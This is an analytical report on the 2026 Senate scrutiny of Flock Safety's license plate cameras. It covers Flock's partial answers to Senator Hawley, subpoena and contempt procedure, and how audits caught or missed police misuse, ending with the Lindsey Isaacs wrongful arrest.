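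Warnock has put more emphasis on national rules. *Warnock demands DOJ action on police license plate reader abuse* (Dukes, 2026) reports that he wants the Justice Department to set guidelines because he thinks local rules cannot stop the abuse. Network sharing supports his view, since a city can discipline its own officers but has no authority over an officer elsewhere who searches its scans. Federal guidance alone might not bind that officer either, but a condition on the department's grant money could.

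Blanche appears less concerned than the senators. In early November he enthusiastically defended plate readers and dismissed privacy fears about them, according to Kyrylenko's *Attorney General Blanche Dismisses Privacy Fears Over Flock Surveillance Cameras* (2026).

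## How Flock and the police answered

Langley answered the subcommittee by letter. The public knows the letter only through Hawley, who read parts of it aloud on 23 September, and through reporters who covered the hearing. *How do you solve a problem like Flock?* (Crimmins, 2026), in the technology newsletter Tech Brew, describes the letter but does not give its date or length.

Langley sent a letter instead of attending, so Hawley could choose which parts to quote, and nobody from Flock was there to supply anything he left out. Flock could still publish the whole letter if it thinks Hawley quoted it unfairly.

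### Who controls the data

By Crimmins's paraphrase, Langley wrote that Flock does not significantly oversee how customers use its images, and that customers can store them however they see fit. Langley's own wording may have been more careful. Hawley treated the statement as an admission, telling the hearing that the systems were "open to just about anybody who subscribes" and that there were "no controls on them."

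About six weeks earlier, Langley had presented much the same arrangement as a virtue, telling the Associated Press that customers own the data, Rankin and Lauer reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your...* (2026). A good argument for this is that police chiefs answer to city governments and sheriffs answer to voters, while Flock answers to its investors. If Flock had to approve searches, a private company in Atlanta would decide which police investigations could go ahead, and its staff would need to read confidential case details to do so. Anyone who worries about Flock's power, as Hawley does, might hesitate to give it that job.

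The argument is strongest when a town searches its own cameras and weaker when outside agencies can search them too. Customers can also give up their control. In his October 2025 letter to Langley, Wyden described local officers sharing their Flock passwords with federal agents, who then ran immigration searches.

Flock does set some limits on its customers. It has filtered searches of some states' data, and it says it caps retention at one year. The cap means little if customers really can store images however they see fit. Langley may have meant only that customers choose a period within Flock's limits, but the five-year agreement in Los Angeles makes it plausible that they can go beyond those limits.

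### What Flock has told Hawley

When Hawley opened his investigation in August, Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel told Solender that the company would be "responding directly to the questions raised" and would explain its technology and safeguards. Lewbel later said that Flock had demonstrated its people search to Hawley's staff, so the company kept at least part of that promise and was more cooperative than Langley's absence suggested.

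It is harder to tell whether Flock answered the annex. Here is how the reported parts of Langley's letter, and the company's other public statements, line up with some of Hawley's main questions:

| Topic in the annex | Reported parts of the letter | Flock's other public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Customers store images as they see fit | Seven days recommended, with a one-year cap |
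| Detecting misuse | No significant oversight of customers' use | A mandatory audit tool |
| Tracking people | Searching images for humans is possible | No facial recognition or biometric template |
| Search reasons | Not mentioned | A case number for each search |
| Nationwide search | Not mentioned | About 75% of police customers take part |

These answers are partial at best. The reported excerpts include none of the figures Hawley requested on retention and misuse, and they don't mention accuracy, data brokers or multi-factor authentication.

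Flock may have given Hawley more information in private. His deadline for the annex had passed two weeks before the hearing, and he had no obligation to read out every answer. But Hawley had said the public wanted to know who could access its data, and a private answer would not tell them.

### Can Flock search for people?

Hawley told the hearing that Flock had admitted in the letter that "it is possible to search for humans in images," and he stressed that he was quoting directly. This line caused more trouble than any other in the letter. Crimmins compared it with Flock's website, where the company states that its cameras "are not designed to search for people, scan faces, or track individuals."

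Flock told Tech Brew that the two statements were compatible. It said people searches work only on images from its "non-license plate reader cameras" and look for visible details, such as glasses or shirt color, rather than "a biometric template." Lewbel said the company had explained the difference between the technologies to Hawley's staff. If it did so before the hearing, Hawley's office knew about a distinction that he left out.

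A biometric template is a set of measurements, taken from a face for example, that lets software recognize the same person again. If the police are looking for a man in a red jacket who ran out of a shop, a clothing search brings up everyone in a red jacket and loses the man once he takes his off. With a template of his face, software might find him a month later in a suit. Langley conceded the ability to search by clothing, but many people hearing Hawley's quotation would have imagined the ability to recognize a person biometrically.

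But Flock's website was misleading too. The company also sells video cameras, and its sales page for FreeForm advertises searches for people. The website's statement would be defensible if it covered only plate readers. As written, it could mislead a council member about to vote on a package of plate readers and video cameras.

Crimmins says the letter is the first time Flock itself has admitted to this capability. That seems wrong, because Flock advertises the capability on its sales page. Gizmodo had also mentioned, in its coverage of Hawley's August letter, that some Flock cameras track people on foot.

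Flock says it blocks searches related to race, skin tone or ethnicity, but 404 Media found police searches that mentioned race. Flock may have added the block afterward, or officers may have found ways around it. Flock's list of blocked subjects does not include political affiliation, and a slogan on a T-shirt is visible in footage.

Sheriff Teeple complained that he could recognize people in Flock's pictures. If those pictures came from plate readers, the fact that Flock's software can't search them for people doesn't answer his complaint. An officer who finds a car by its plate can open the picture and see who is standing next to it.

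### The August changes

Flock had begun changing its product before Hawley wrote to it. It announced changes on 13 August, and Langley discussed them with Rankin and Lauer. They would include a shorter retention period, a mandatory audit tool and lockouts, which cut off access to the system. The Washington Examiner's *Hawley opens investigation into ‘unprecedented’ scale of Flock surveillance* (2026) also lists a case number for each search among the changes.

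The case number addresses one of Hawley's better examples, the Milwaukee officer who looked up his girlfriend's plate. It makes lying a little harder, but an officer can still enter a number from an unrelated burglary unless somebody checks it.

Benzinga's *Josh Hawley Demands Answers From Flock Safety* (2026) reports that Flock's audit tool identified an employee in a misuse case in St. Charles County, in Hawley's home state of Missouri. One case can't show how much misuse the tool misses, but it contradicts the claim that there are no controls.

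Flock's mandatory audit tool is probably meant for its customers. Flock supplies software that flags suspicious searches, and the police department decides what to do about them. If so, Flock can have the tool and still do no significant oversight itself. Langley's August interview and September letter would then be consistent, and Hawley's complaint that the manufacturers leave oversight to their customers would also be fair.

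"Flock seems to change its story from week to week," Marlow, the American Civil Liberties Union's witness, told the hearing, as Crimmins reports. He complained that the company never acknowledges that its security procedures do nothing to prevent misuse. "Nothing" is too strong, since an officer who expects an audit has a reason not to look up an ex-girlfriend. But Marlow has a point about the timing, because Wyden had complained about the free-text reason box in October 2025, and customers had terminated 39 contracts in the first five months of 2026.

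Flock told Axios that it had been "listening to customers, communities, and civil liberties groups." That may well be true, and losing contracts presumably made it listen more closely.

Flock also says it does not sell data, according to the Washington Examiner. Hawley did not raise this question in his annex, and the claim, if true, would set Flock apart from Motorola Solutions. But much of what a police department gets from a Flock subscription is access to scans from other customers' cameras, so Flock could make money from these shared records even if it never sells them to a broker.

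### A million investigations

Flock's main argument is that its cameras work. According to company figures reported by Solender, they have "aided" about 1 million investigations and helped police locate some 10,000 missing people. If those numbers are even roughly right, any rule that made the cameras much less useful would also harm people.

Flock does not appear to have explained how it calculated either number. It could have counted searches that included a case number, asked departments to report their successes, or surveyed some customers and scaled up the results. These methods could give very different totals. For example, if three departments search for the same stolen car, counting searches might record three investigations instead of one.

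The million figure also depends heavily on what counts as "aided." The word arguably covers a detective who uses Flock to confirm that a suspect's car was in town and then solves the case from a fingerprint. It also covers a detective who would have had no suspect without the cameras, as in the Brown University case. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the million are of the second kind.

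The figure for missing people has the same problem. Many missing people come home or turn up without help from a camera. Flock deserves credit for those whom police would not have found otherwise, or would have found too late. Even a few hundred such rescues would be a serious benefit, but the total of 10,000 doesn't show how many there were.

With about 5,000 police customers, a million investigations works out to 200 per customer, and 10,000 missing people to two. The figures have no stated time period, so they could cover one year or most of the company's history. At the current rate of 20 billion scans a month, the cameras would have made about 240,000 scans per investigation even if all million investigations took place in a single year.

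That ratio doesn't make the system a failure, because a scan costs very little and nobody knows in advance which one will matter. But it quantifies Hawley's objection that nearly everyone in the database did nothing wrong.

Flock could produce better evidence than this. It logs every search, so an independent researcher could take a random sample of searches from several departments and follow each case to its outcome. Researchers could also study cities that have dropped the cameras. If the cameras help police solve many crimes that would otherwise go unsolved, the share of crimes solved should fall in those cities compared with similar ones that kept them. Denver would be a poor choice for this comparison because it replaced Flock's cameras with Axon's.

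### The police case

Teeple, the only police officer on the witness list, came to criticize Flock. The reported parts of his testimony are about the company's honesty and the risk of identifying people. But he had recently given one of the better testimonials for the cameras.

In mid-August a hit-and-run driver injured a boy in Pinal County. Teeple said Flock's cameras were "instrumental" in finding a suspect, according to *Pinal County sheriff* (Blasius, 2026), a report for the Phoenix station ABC15. Teeple had already announced that his county was leaving the network, so either its cameras were still running or his deputies had access to someone else's.

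Teeple's praise for the product is consistent with his decision to cancel it. Weiss had reported his view that the Fourth Amendment concerns outweighed any benefit, which doesn't rule out a real benefit. His praise is also more credible than most because he was not trying to justify a purchase. A customer like him is worrying for Flock because he cancelled the product even though he believed it worked.

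Tempe, Arizona, removed its Flock cameras even though the city said that they had helped its police and that monthly audits had found no misuse, according to Fortune (2026). Better audits and more success stories would not have kept the city as a customer. Tempe leans Democratic, but Cave Creek, a small Republican-leaning town north of Phoenix, turned against Flock at around the same time. Fortune counts the two as at least the ninth and tenth Arizona communities to drop or restrict the cameras within a year.

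Police who still want the cameras have made their case mostly in state legislatures. In February 2026 the heads of Oregon's associations of sheriffs and police chiefs sent state senators a collection of success stories, sorted by type of use (Magill and Harnden, 2026, *SB 1516*). These stories can show the range of uses for the cameras but not how often a search turns up nothing useful, which legislators would need to know to weigh the successes against the amount of data collected.

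The police chief of Durango, Colorado, offered more of an argument when he spoke to state senators about a bill that would require a warrant to search plate data. He called the technology "a rearview mirror narrowly focusing on one vehicle," The Durango Herald reports, and said this increased privacy for drivers who were not involved. He is right compared with some alternatives. Without plate data, police looking for a gray sedan might stop every gray sedan they see, or watch hours of video of everyone who drove past.

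However, the chief was describing how police search the records, and Hawley's complaint begins with their collection. The cameras have to record all the other vehicles before police can focus on one, so someone who objects to the recording will not be reassured that officers look at only a small part of it.

The chief also argued that police use plate data at the start of an investigation, to gather "bread crumbs" that help establish reasonable suspicion, the modest level of evidence that can justify a brief stop. A search warrant requires probable cause, a higher standard. If officers needed a warrant to look at the data, he warned, "most investigations will never begin."

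The chief's "most" is hard to believe, because police investigated crimes before they had plate readers, and they often have a witness or a victim to start with. The argument is stronger for cases that begin with little more than a partial plate or the color of a car. The cameras are most likely to make a difference in those cases, so legislators should take the objection seriously even if they think the chief exaggerates.

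### Flock asks for state rules

By November, Flock was accepting part of Hawley's argument, that the rules should not depend on the company alone. Chenoweth (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Facing backlash, Flock calls for state rules on its cameras*, that Flock had told the Arizona Capitol Times it expected many bills to regulate plate readers in 2027 and agreed that the technology needed further guardrails. In August, the company had mostly offered changes that it could make, and reverse, by itself.

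A state law could also help Flock's business. Cities that drop Flock often switch to another supplier, and Crimmins notes that Axon and Motorola sell technology that does the same or similar things. The law would apply to those companies too, and a council that wanted to keep its Flock cameras could tell residents that the state had made them safer. Benn Jordan, a critic of Flock who once hacked one of its cameras, also wants rules for the whole industry. He told the senators, "This doesn't go away by removing one company from the equation."

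State rules would still leave a gap for searches from other states. Flock could close some of that gap by applying each state's rules to every search of that state's data, wherever the officer is, but it would need stronger controls than the filters it offered Oregon.

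## Whether the Senate can make the CEO appear

The Senate can compel Langley to testify, but Hawley would need the chairman of the full Judiciary Committee to issue a subpoena. If Langley defied it, only a vote of the whole Senate could send the matter to prosecutors or to a court.

As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign of a subpoena, a second invitation or later testimony by Langley, though Hawley's staff may have been negotiating in private. *Congress Asks* (2026), posted on 4 December by DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, still described lawmakers as examining the company.

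### Who can issue a subpoena

Under Rule IX of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure*, the chair of the full committee may subpoena a witness, including for a subcommittee hearing, with the agreement of the ranking member or by a vote of the committee. In 2026 the chair was Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, so Hawley had to persuade him and then either Durbin, the ranking member, or the committee. Solender's August account was close but not exact. He wrote that Hawley could seek a subpoena but would need "the assent of Democratic leadership on his subcommittee," and did not mention Grassley.

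Durbin's agreement counts because he is the ranking member of the full committee. He is also the ranking member of Hawley's subcommittee, so in practice Solender named the right Democrat.

The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) shows that other committees have different rules. On the Banking Committee, a subcommittee chairman can subpoena a witness with the agreement of the subcommittee's ranking member, which is roughly the arrangement Solender described. Senate Rule XXVI also lets subcommittees issue subpoenas. Hawley could try to rely on that rule directly, but that would give Langley's lawyers an argument that the subpoena was invalid.

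Grassley could sign a subpoena without holding a meeting if Durbin agreed. Durbin may already have helped Hawley by consenting to short notice for the hearing. The committee must give seven days' public notice unless the chair, with the ranking member's consent, finds good cause for less. Hawley announced the hearing five days ahead, so Durbin's consent was required unless the committee had posted a notice earlier.

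But supporting a hearing is a smaller step than supporting a subpoena. In 2023, when Durbin chaired the committee, he defended subpoenas for people who were refusing to cooperate after the committee had "exhausted its other options," according to Vote Smart's *Durbin Unveils Intended Motion for Subpoena Authorization at Senate Judiciary Committee Meeting*. He criticized Republicans for once authorizing subpoenas for more than 50 named people without first contacting most of them. Langley had sent a letter, and his company had demonstrated its software to Hawley's staff. By Durbin's standard, a subpoena in September would have been premature. A second invitation with a month's notice would have made the case for one much stronger.

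A committee vote could replace Durbin's agreement, but a united minority could obstruct it. The committee needs nine members present to do business, including at least two from the minority, so Democrats could block a vote by staying away. If they attended and kept talking, ending debate would take twelve votes, including one from the minority. Any member can also delay an item for a week. But the Democrats were hardly united in defending Langley. Schiff, who had written to him about misuse that same month, sits on the committee, as does Booker.

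Authorizing a subpoena may not secure compliance, as Durbin found in 2023 when he sought to subpoena Harlan Crow, a billionaire friend of Justice Clarence Thomas, and the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo for an inquiry into Supreme Court ethics. Roll Call's *Senate Democrats authorize subpoenas related to Supreme Court ethics probe* (2023) describes Durbin continuing the roll call while Lindsey Graham, the committee's top Republican, tried to raise a point of order and other Republicans walked out. Crow's office said the Democrats had broken the committee's rules. Crow later supplied some information, but Leo refused to comply with his subpoena, and the Senate never voted to enforce it.

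The committee was more successful when the parties agreed. In November 2023 Durbin and Graham announced subpoenas for the chief executives of Snap, Discord and X, who had declined to testify about child safety online. Discord and X would not accept the subpoenas, so the committee asked the US Marshals to deliver them. All three executives testified on 31 January 2024, about ten weeks after the announcement. A subpoena for Langley would resemble this case more than Leo's if Durbin and Grassley both backed it.

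Hawley also sits on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Its chairman can issue a subpoena after notifying the ranking member, whose agreement is not required. Using that committee would have bypassed Durbin, but Hawley would have had to persuade its chairman to take on his investigation.

### If Langley defied a subpoena

A witness who thinks a Senate subpoena is improper usually can't get a court to cancel it in advance, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975). The witness has to comply, negotiate, or refuse and risk one of two kinds of enforcement.

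Criminal contempt of Congress punishes a witness for refusing to testify but does not force the witness to answer. It is a misdemeanor that carries one to twelve months in jail and a fine. The committee reports the refusal, the Senate votes, and the case goes to the US attorney for the District of Columbia. The statute requires the prosecutor to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department treats the decision as its own. It charged Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, within weeks of a House contempt vote in 2021, but declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff. Bannon did not go to prison until July 2024, and he never gave the testimony.

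The nearest precedent involving a chief executive is the case of Ralph de la Torre, who ran Steward Health Care, a bankrupt hospital chain. A Senate committee voted to subpoena him in July 2024, and he skipped the hearing on 12 September. On 25 September, the Senate voted unanimously to hold him in criminal contempt, its first such vote in more than 50 years. The Senate can therefore act within two weeks when nobody objects, but prosecutors announced no contempt charge in the months that followed. In Langley's case, the decision whether to charge him would fall to a Justice Department under Blanche, who has publicly defended plate readers.

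The Senate can also sue. A federal statute lets it ask the district court in Washington to order a private person to comply, and someone who disobeys the order can be fined or jailed until he does. The Senate doesn't need the Justice Department to act, but the process is slow. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed documents from Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site. The Senate voted 96–0 to sue in March 2016, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. Ferrer appeared at a hearing in January 2017 but invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself.

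Both kinds of enforcement need a Senate resolution, which opponents can filibuster unless 60 senators vote to end debate. The filibuster didn't matter with Ferrer or de la Torre, because no senator wanted to be seen protecting them. Flock has much more support, including from police departments in nearly every state. Even so, few chief executives want to risk a vote, so a subpoena alone would probably get Langley to appear.

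### What a letter risks

The law against lying to Congress very likely applies to Langley's letter. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, knowingly making a materially false statement in a congressional investigation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, whether or not the speaker is under oath. For Congress, the statute covers only administrative matters and investigations carried out under the authority of a committee or subcommittee. Hawley's inquiry very likely qualifies, although a defense lawyer might argue that a letter signed by one senator is not a subcommittee investigation.

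Perjury, which applies to sworn testimony, carries the same maximum sentence as lying to Congress without an oath, so the oath adds less legal risk than people tend to assume. It does make a case easier to bring, because the witness has personally sworn to an answer and the case doesn't depend on whether the investigation was properly authorized. The Judiciary Committee's rules allow a single senator to take sworn testimony, so Hawley could have put Langley under oath even if no other senator had attended.

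Neither law does much about answers that are true but misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that the questioner should have pressed him. A senator can press a witness in a hearing, but not when the answers come by letter.

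### Live testimony or written answers

The better argument for making Langley appear is therefore that senators could have asked him follow-up questions, such as whether customers can exceed Flock's one-year retention cap and who approves it, or what he meant by searching for humans in images. A public hearing would also have let residents of towns with Flock cameras see him answer.

Most of Hawley's annex, however, calls for a written reply. A chief executive is unlikely to know from memory the number of confirmed misuse cases each year or the accuracy rate for complete plate reads, and a wrong guess would be worse than no answer. Engineers and auditors can check a written reply before the company sends it.

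Litigation is another reason for caution, since anything Langley says could help people who are suing Flock or its customers. But litigation does not excuse a witness from answering, as the Supreme Court held in *Sinclair v. United States* (1929). In 2024, de la Torre's lawyers unsuccessfully asked for a delay, citing Steward's bankruptcy.

Langley also had reason to expect a hearing held partly for show, given its title and witness list. At the January 2024 session with the technology executives, Hawley pressed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to apologize to bereaved families sitting behind him, and Zuckerberg stood up and did so. The apology was a rare moment of public accountability, but the committee learned almost nothing from it about how Meta's products work.

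The two formats work best if Langley first answers the annex in writing, then takes live questions about whatever is missing or contradictory. The committee could also depose him. Its rules make depositions private by default, and he would answer under oath, with staff from both parties taking part on equal terms. That would remove most of the grandstanding, but the public could not watch.

### The Zuckerberg invitation

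Hawley had also sought a CEO's testimony in April 2025. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told his subcommittee that the company had worked with the Chinese Communist Party and misled Congress about it. The next day, Hawley invited Mark Zuckerberg, the company's CEO, to testify under oath at a second hearing. His office published the letter as *‘We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth’* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025), with a headline that presented the invitation as a demand.

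Hawley had a stronger case against Meta than against Flock, with sworn testimony from an insider and a specific allegation that an executive had lied under oath. He was also more flexible with Zuckerberg, offering to work with him on a date. Meta disputed the testimony, and a spokesperson told The Hill that the company does not operate its services in China (*Hawley calls on Zuckerberg to appear before Congress following whistleblower testimony*).

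The invitation to Zuckerberg appears to have lapsed. There is no public sign that he testified in response or that the committee subpoenaed him. Langley's advisers would have known this, and it may have made Hawley's invitation look easier to refuse.

### What changes in January 2027

Hawley will lose the subcommittee chairmanship when the new Congress convenes, because Democrats won the Senate in November (CBS News, *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026). K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) puts their majority at at least 54 seats. Durbin is retiring, and in *Democrats Flip the Senate*, Jenner & Block expects Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island to lead the full committee.

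It is less certain who will be the Judiciary Committee's top Republican. Sivak (2026), in *Mike Lee says Judiciary chairmanship ‘hard to turn down’*, reported in July that Lee, a Utah senator, was interested in the chair if Republicans kept their majority. Republicans lost the majority, so Lee or any other Republican can now become only the ranking member.

If the committee keeps its rules, Whitehouse will need that Republican's agreement or a committee vote to subpoena Langley. If Hawley is still on the committee, he could help the Democrats hold that vote by counting as one of the two minority members needed for a quorum and casting the minority vote needed to end debate. The committee can rewrite its rules in January.

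Whitehouse may have little interest in Flock. According to a Bloomberg Law report that Yemi summarizes in *Trump DOJ’s worst nightmare is about to take the Senate gavel*, Whitehouse plans to focus on the Justice Department, and the filibuster will make his subpoenas hard to enforce. He also represents Rhode Island, where Flock's cameras helped police find the Brown University suspect, which might make him more sympathetic to the company than Hawley is.

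The House could move faster than the Senate. K&L Gates expects Robert Garcia to chair the House Oversight Committee, where the current rules let the chair issue a subpoena after only consulting the ranking member. Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats, more than the simple majority needed for a contempt vote. Garcia helped start the 2025 House inquiry into Flock, and K&L Gates lists companies' inappropriate use of personal data among his committee's likely targets. If Langley receives a subpoena in 2027, it may well come from Garcia.

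## Whether existing controls catch misuse and mistaken matches

The controls on Flock searches record misuse more reliably than they alert anyone to it. In Milwaukee and Indianapolis, the evidence was in the audit log for months before a victim or a newspaper found it. A careful department can catch most mistaken matches before they affect a driver, but an auditor looking for misuse would overlook them because the officers involved are doing their jobs.

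### The five controls

An officer needs a login to search. Los Angeles police get one only after a two-hour course and a quiz, and the department deactivates accounts that go unused for 90 days, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). These controls keep out strangers and former employees, but most people accused of misuse had permission to use the system.

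Officers can also use each other's logins. One of the Indianapolis officers told investigators he had used the credentials of a colleague who had once logged in on his laptop during a training exercise, so anyone checking the log would have suspected the colleague first. The officer searched for his ex-wife's plate more than 1,000 times in a year, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026), which quotes The Washington Post at length.

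The officer then has to give a reason for the search. In Los Angeles, Flock's search form has free-text boxes for the case details and the reason, and a menu of offense types. The inspector general found the entries inconsistent, which made auditing much harder. A September headline that Slashdot carried lists "LMAO" and "IDK" among the reasons police had given. A false but plausible reason would be harder to spot than these.

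In July 2025 the Los Angeles department's technology staff looked for searches containing "immigration" or "ICE" and found none. This is mildly reassuring, but keyword checks have the same weakness as the filters Flock offered Oregon.

The audit log is harder to falsify than the reason box, but it can catch misuse only if it is preserved and someone reads it. In Oconee County, South Carolina, the sheriff tried to end his Flock contract days after council members asked to see the audit logs. Ending it would have triggered a mass deletion of data. The sheriff said he wanted to save taxpayers money. *South Carolina County Demands Preservation Of Flock Audit Logs* (Wood, 2026) reports that the council called a special meeting on 26 August to have the records preserved.

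Supervisor review of searches varies by department. The Roseville Police Department in California says its internal affairs unit audits searches every 60 days. Los Angeles policy calls for periodic audits, but the unit responsible has issued only one report, in 2022. Indianapolis had no regular audits until recently. Sharing scans between agencies makes review harder. Los Angeles shares its scans with 15 other California agencies and does not regularly inspect what they search for, so it relies on each agency to police its own officers.

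Flock's monitoring consists mainly of its audit tool. Such software should be good at detecting an officer who looks up the same plate every day, but it will have more trouble with one who looks up a stranger once, learns which gym she uses, and stops. It also can't identify a plate as belonging to an officer's ex-wife without information about the officer's private life, which few people would want Flock to collect.

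### Who found the misuse

The table below covers the cases Hawley cited, the Indianapolis arrests, and three other cases where it is clear how the misuse was discovered.

| Place | Reported searches | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 179 in two months | A victim, on a public website |
| St. Charles County, Missouri | Not published | The police department, after Flock told the chief about its audit tool |
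| Indianapolis, first officer | 3,759 in ten months | The Washington Post |
| Indianapolis, wider abuse | Over 1,000 by one officer | The police department, in an audit that followed |
| Florida sheriff's deputy | 300 | Reporters at TCPalm, reading audit data |
| Menasha, Wisconsin | Not published | An ex-girlfriend, who complained to another department |
| Chandler, Arizona | Not published | The city, in a routine audit |

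The Florida case comes from a running list kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), and the Menasha case comes from its *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. The table can't show what share of misuse the controls catch, because departments may discipline officers without telling the public. Outsiders still had to find several of these cases, even though the misuse was not subtle.

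Milwaukee police officer Josue Ayala searched for one license plate 55 times and another 124 times between 26 March and 26 May 2025, according to the criminal complaint quoted in CBS 58's *MPD officer criminally charged, accused of using license plate recognition system*. That is about three searches a day. Hawley gives the same numbers in his letter but says the 124 searches were for the plate of Ayala's girlfriend. He seems to have swapped them, because FOX6 News' *Flock search misuse* gives the larger number for her former partner's plate.

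Nobody in the department questioned the one-word reason Ayala gave each time. One of the victims looked up their own plate on haveibeenflocked.com, a site that collects audit data published by some local governments, and told the police. The Milwaukee Police Department says in *Milwaukee Police Officer Charged with Misconduct for Misuse of Flock Technology* (2026) that it learned of the allegation in December 2025, more than six months after the last search in the complaint.

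The "private citizen" whom Hawley credits with looking up "his own plate" may have been a police officer. TMJ4 reports that one of the two victims was a fellow Milwaukee officer who was dating Ayala's ex-girlfriend. If he was the one who checked the website, even a member of the department learned about the searches from the public copy of the log.

Ayala resigned, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation. Prosecutors have since accused one of the two detectives assigned to investigate him of misusing Flock too, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police Flock misuse, detective accused of misconduct*. The department eventually took away most officers' access, a blunter measure than better auditing.

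Publishing the log was the control that worked in Milwaukee, but it also lets anyone, including a suspect, check whether the police have searched for a plate. Publishing after a delay would reduce that problem but would also give a stalker more time.

**St. Charles County.** This case is the strongest evidence in favor of Flock's audit tool, though Hawley cites it as evidence of a "woeful lack of safeguards." KCUR's *A Missouri police department axes Flock cameras after staffer's 'egregious misuse'* (2026) reports that Chief Kurt Frisz learned of a civilian employee's abnormal searches two days after Flock representatives told him about the tool. The employee admitted using the data for personal reasons and resigned after receiving notice of termination.

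The audit covered searches only from 1 January and did not give easy access to the employee's complete history, so Frisz had to order an internal investigation. The department found no other patterns of unauthorized use in the period it checked. It cancelled Flock anyway and kept its plate readers from another vendor, which Frisz said offered better checks and balances.

Chandler similarly gave up its 40 cameras after a routine audit found a use of the system that police work could not explain, the first in three years, according to the City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock's Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). Such outcomes give a police chief who wants to keep the cameras a reason not to check the system's log too closely.

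Prosecutors charged five Indianapolis police officers on 23 September, the day of the Senate hearing. The charges have not been proven. ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026) credits the police department with identifying the potential misuse and referring it to prosecutors. But Ryan Mears, the county prosecutor, said that "a lot of this was initiated by The Washington Post."

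The Post used public information to identify an officer who appeared to be tracking his wife and two acquaintances. He averaged about 12 searches a day. Chief Tanya Terry suspended an officer and ordered an audit of the whole system, which found wider abuse. Prosecutors accuse another officer, an 18-year veteran, of using the cameras to follow several women. They say he arrived at one woman's gym within an hour of her at least nine times in about seven weeks.

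Mears said many of the proposed guardrails would not have prevented any of this, and he asked whether the cameras need independent or judicial oversight. He is probably right about prevention, since an officer willing to impersonate an FBI agent, as prosecutors say this one did, would readily invent a case number. But a weekly list of the plates each officer had searched most often, which can be produced without AI, would have almost immediately exposed someone making 12 lookups a day.

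The Washington Post counted at least 100 police department employees nationwide who were charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. The count covers every kind of unauthorized use, though the Post says many of the cases involved partners and exes. Britt and Warnock's letter gave a lower count, perhaps partly because the Post included civilian employees.

A hundred people is a tiny fraction of those with access to plate readers at thousands of departments, but measuring how common misuse is would require checking a random sample of searches against case files.

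### Lindsey Isaacs

On the night of 4 October 2025, the driver of a Dodge Durango set off a chain of collisions on Interstate 4 near DeBary, Florida, and drove away. The crash killed a motorcyclist, Joaquin Deno, and a married couple, Jorge and Nancy Salinas. Isaacs's arrest in the case did not result from a corrupt officer or a misread plate.

A Flock camera about three miles west of the crash scene recorded Isaacs's black Durango heading toward it at 9:51 p.m. The crash happened at about 9:53, according to Tech Times UK's *Police Used Flock Camera Footage to Jail Innocent Woman for 13 Days* (2026). The recording was correct, but it showed only that the car had passed the camera in that direction.

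Investigators inferred the rest. Plate reader data led them to Isaacs's apartment complex that night, and FlaglerLive reports that sheriff's deputies decided the damage on her car matched the damage on a Ford Focus that the fleeing driver had hit. One witness remembered a black Durango. Isaacs's account also gave them reason for suspicion. She said she had not gone anywhere after 6:30 p.m. and that someone must have stolen her car, but the Florida Highway Patrol's affidavit says video showed her at a shop in Davenport at 8:20.

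The camera record alone isn't enough to establish whether Isaacs was the fleeing driver. Covering three miles in two minutes takes an average of 90 miles an hour, which fits a fleeing driver whom the witness put at 100 to 115. At 70 miles an hour, Isaacs would still have been more than half a mile short of the crash. But both times are given only to the minute, so the gap could have been almost three minutes, long enough for an ordinary driver to reach the scene. Isaacs's attorney says his team's analysis puts her beyond the crash site when the collision happened.

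Other evidence could have shown that the match was mistaken. A 911 caller had described a maroon Durango and given a partial plate that did not match Isaacs's, and another witness had the other car's full plate. FOX 35 Orlando's *Wrongful hit-and-run arrest* found none of this in Isaacs's arrest report. Investigators had also found red or maroon paint on the Focus. The Highway Patrol kept Isaacs's car for six months before arresting her, and she says in her lawsuit that the agency never downloaded the event data recorder, which stores a car's speed and other readings around a crash.

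Isaacs surrendered on 17 April 2026 on eight felony counts and spent 13 days in jail. A specialist Highway Patrol team then examined the Durango and found no damage that suggested a crash. On 22 May prosecutors declined to pursue the case, and that night police booked another woman, whom they accuse of driving a maroon Durango. Hawley's letter says the dismissal came "seven months later," which is correct counting from the crash, but it came five weeks after the arrest.

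Isaacs is suing two troopers in federal court. She alleges that they swore her car had damage it did not have, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida woman wrongly arrested in deadly I-4 crash sues FHP troopers*. The Highway Patrol has said it cannot comment on pending litigation, though Isaacs says its head apologized to her personally.

The Flock data behind Isaacs's arrest was not wrong, and she does not claim that it was. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) nevertheless blames the arrest on data "that was wrong." When asked whether she blamed the cameras or how police interpreted them, Isaacs blamed the police. Flock points out that her legal complaint calls its evidence "exculpatory," and says its cameras provide leads and do not identify perpetrators.

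That defense is fair, but it leaves out how Isaacs became a suspect. Durangos are fairly common, and the kind of description search Hawley's letter mentions can lead police to an innocent owner within hours, before anyone has compared the witnesses' accounts. Once troopers had a name and a car in the evidence lot, they had less reason to look for a maroon car. Without the camera, they might have started with the partial plate.

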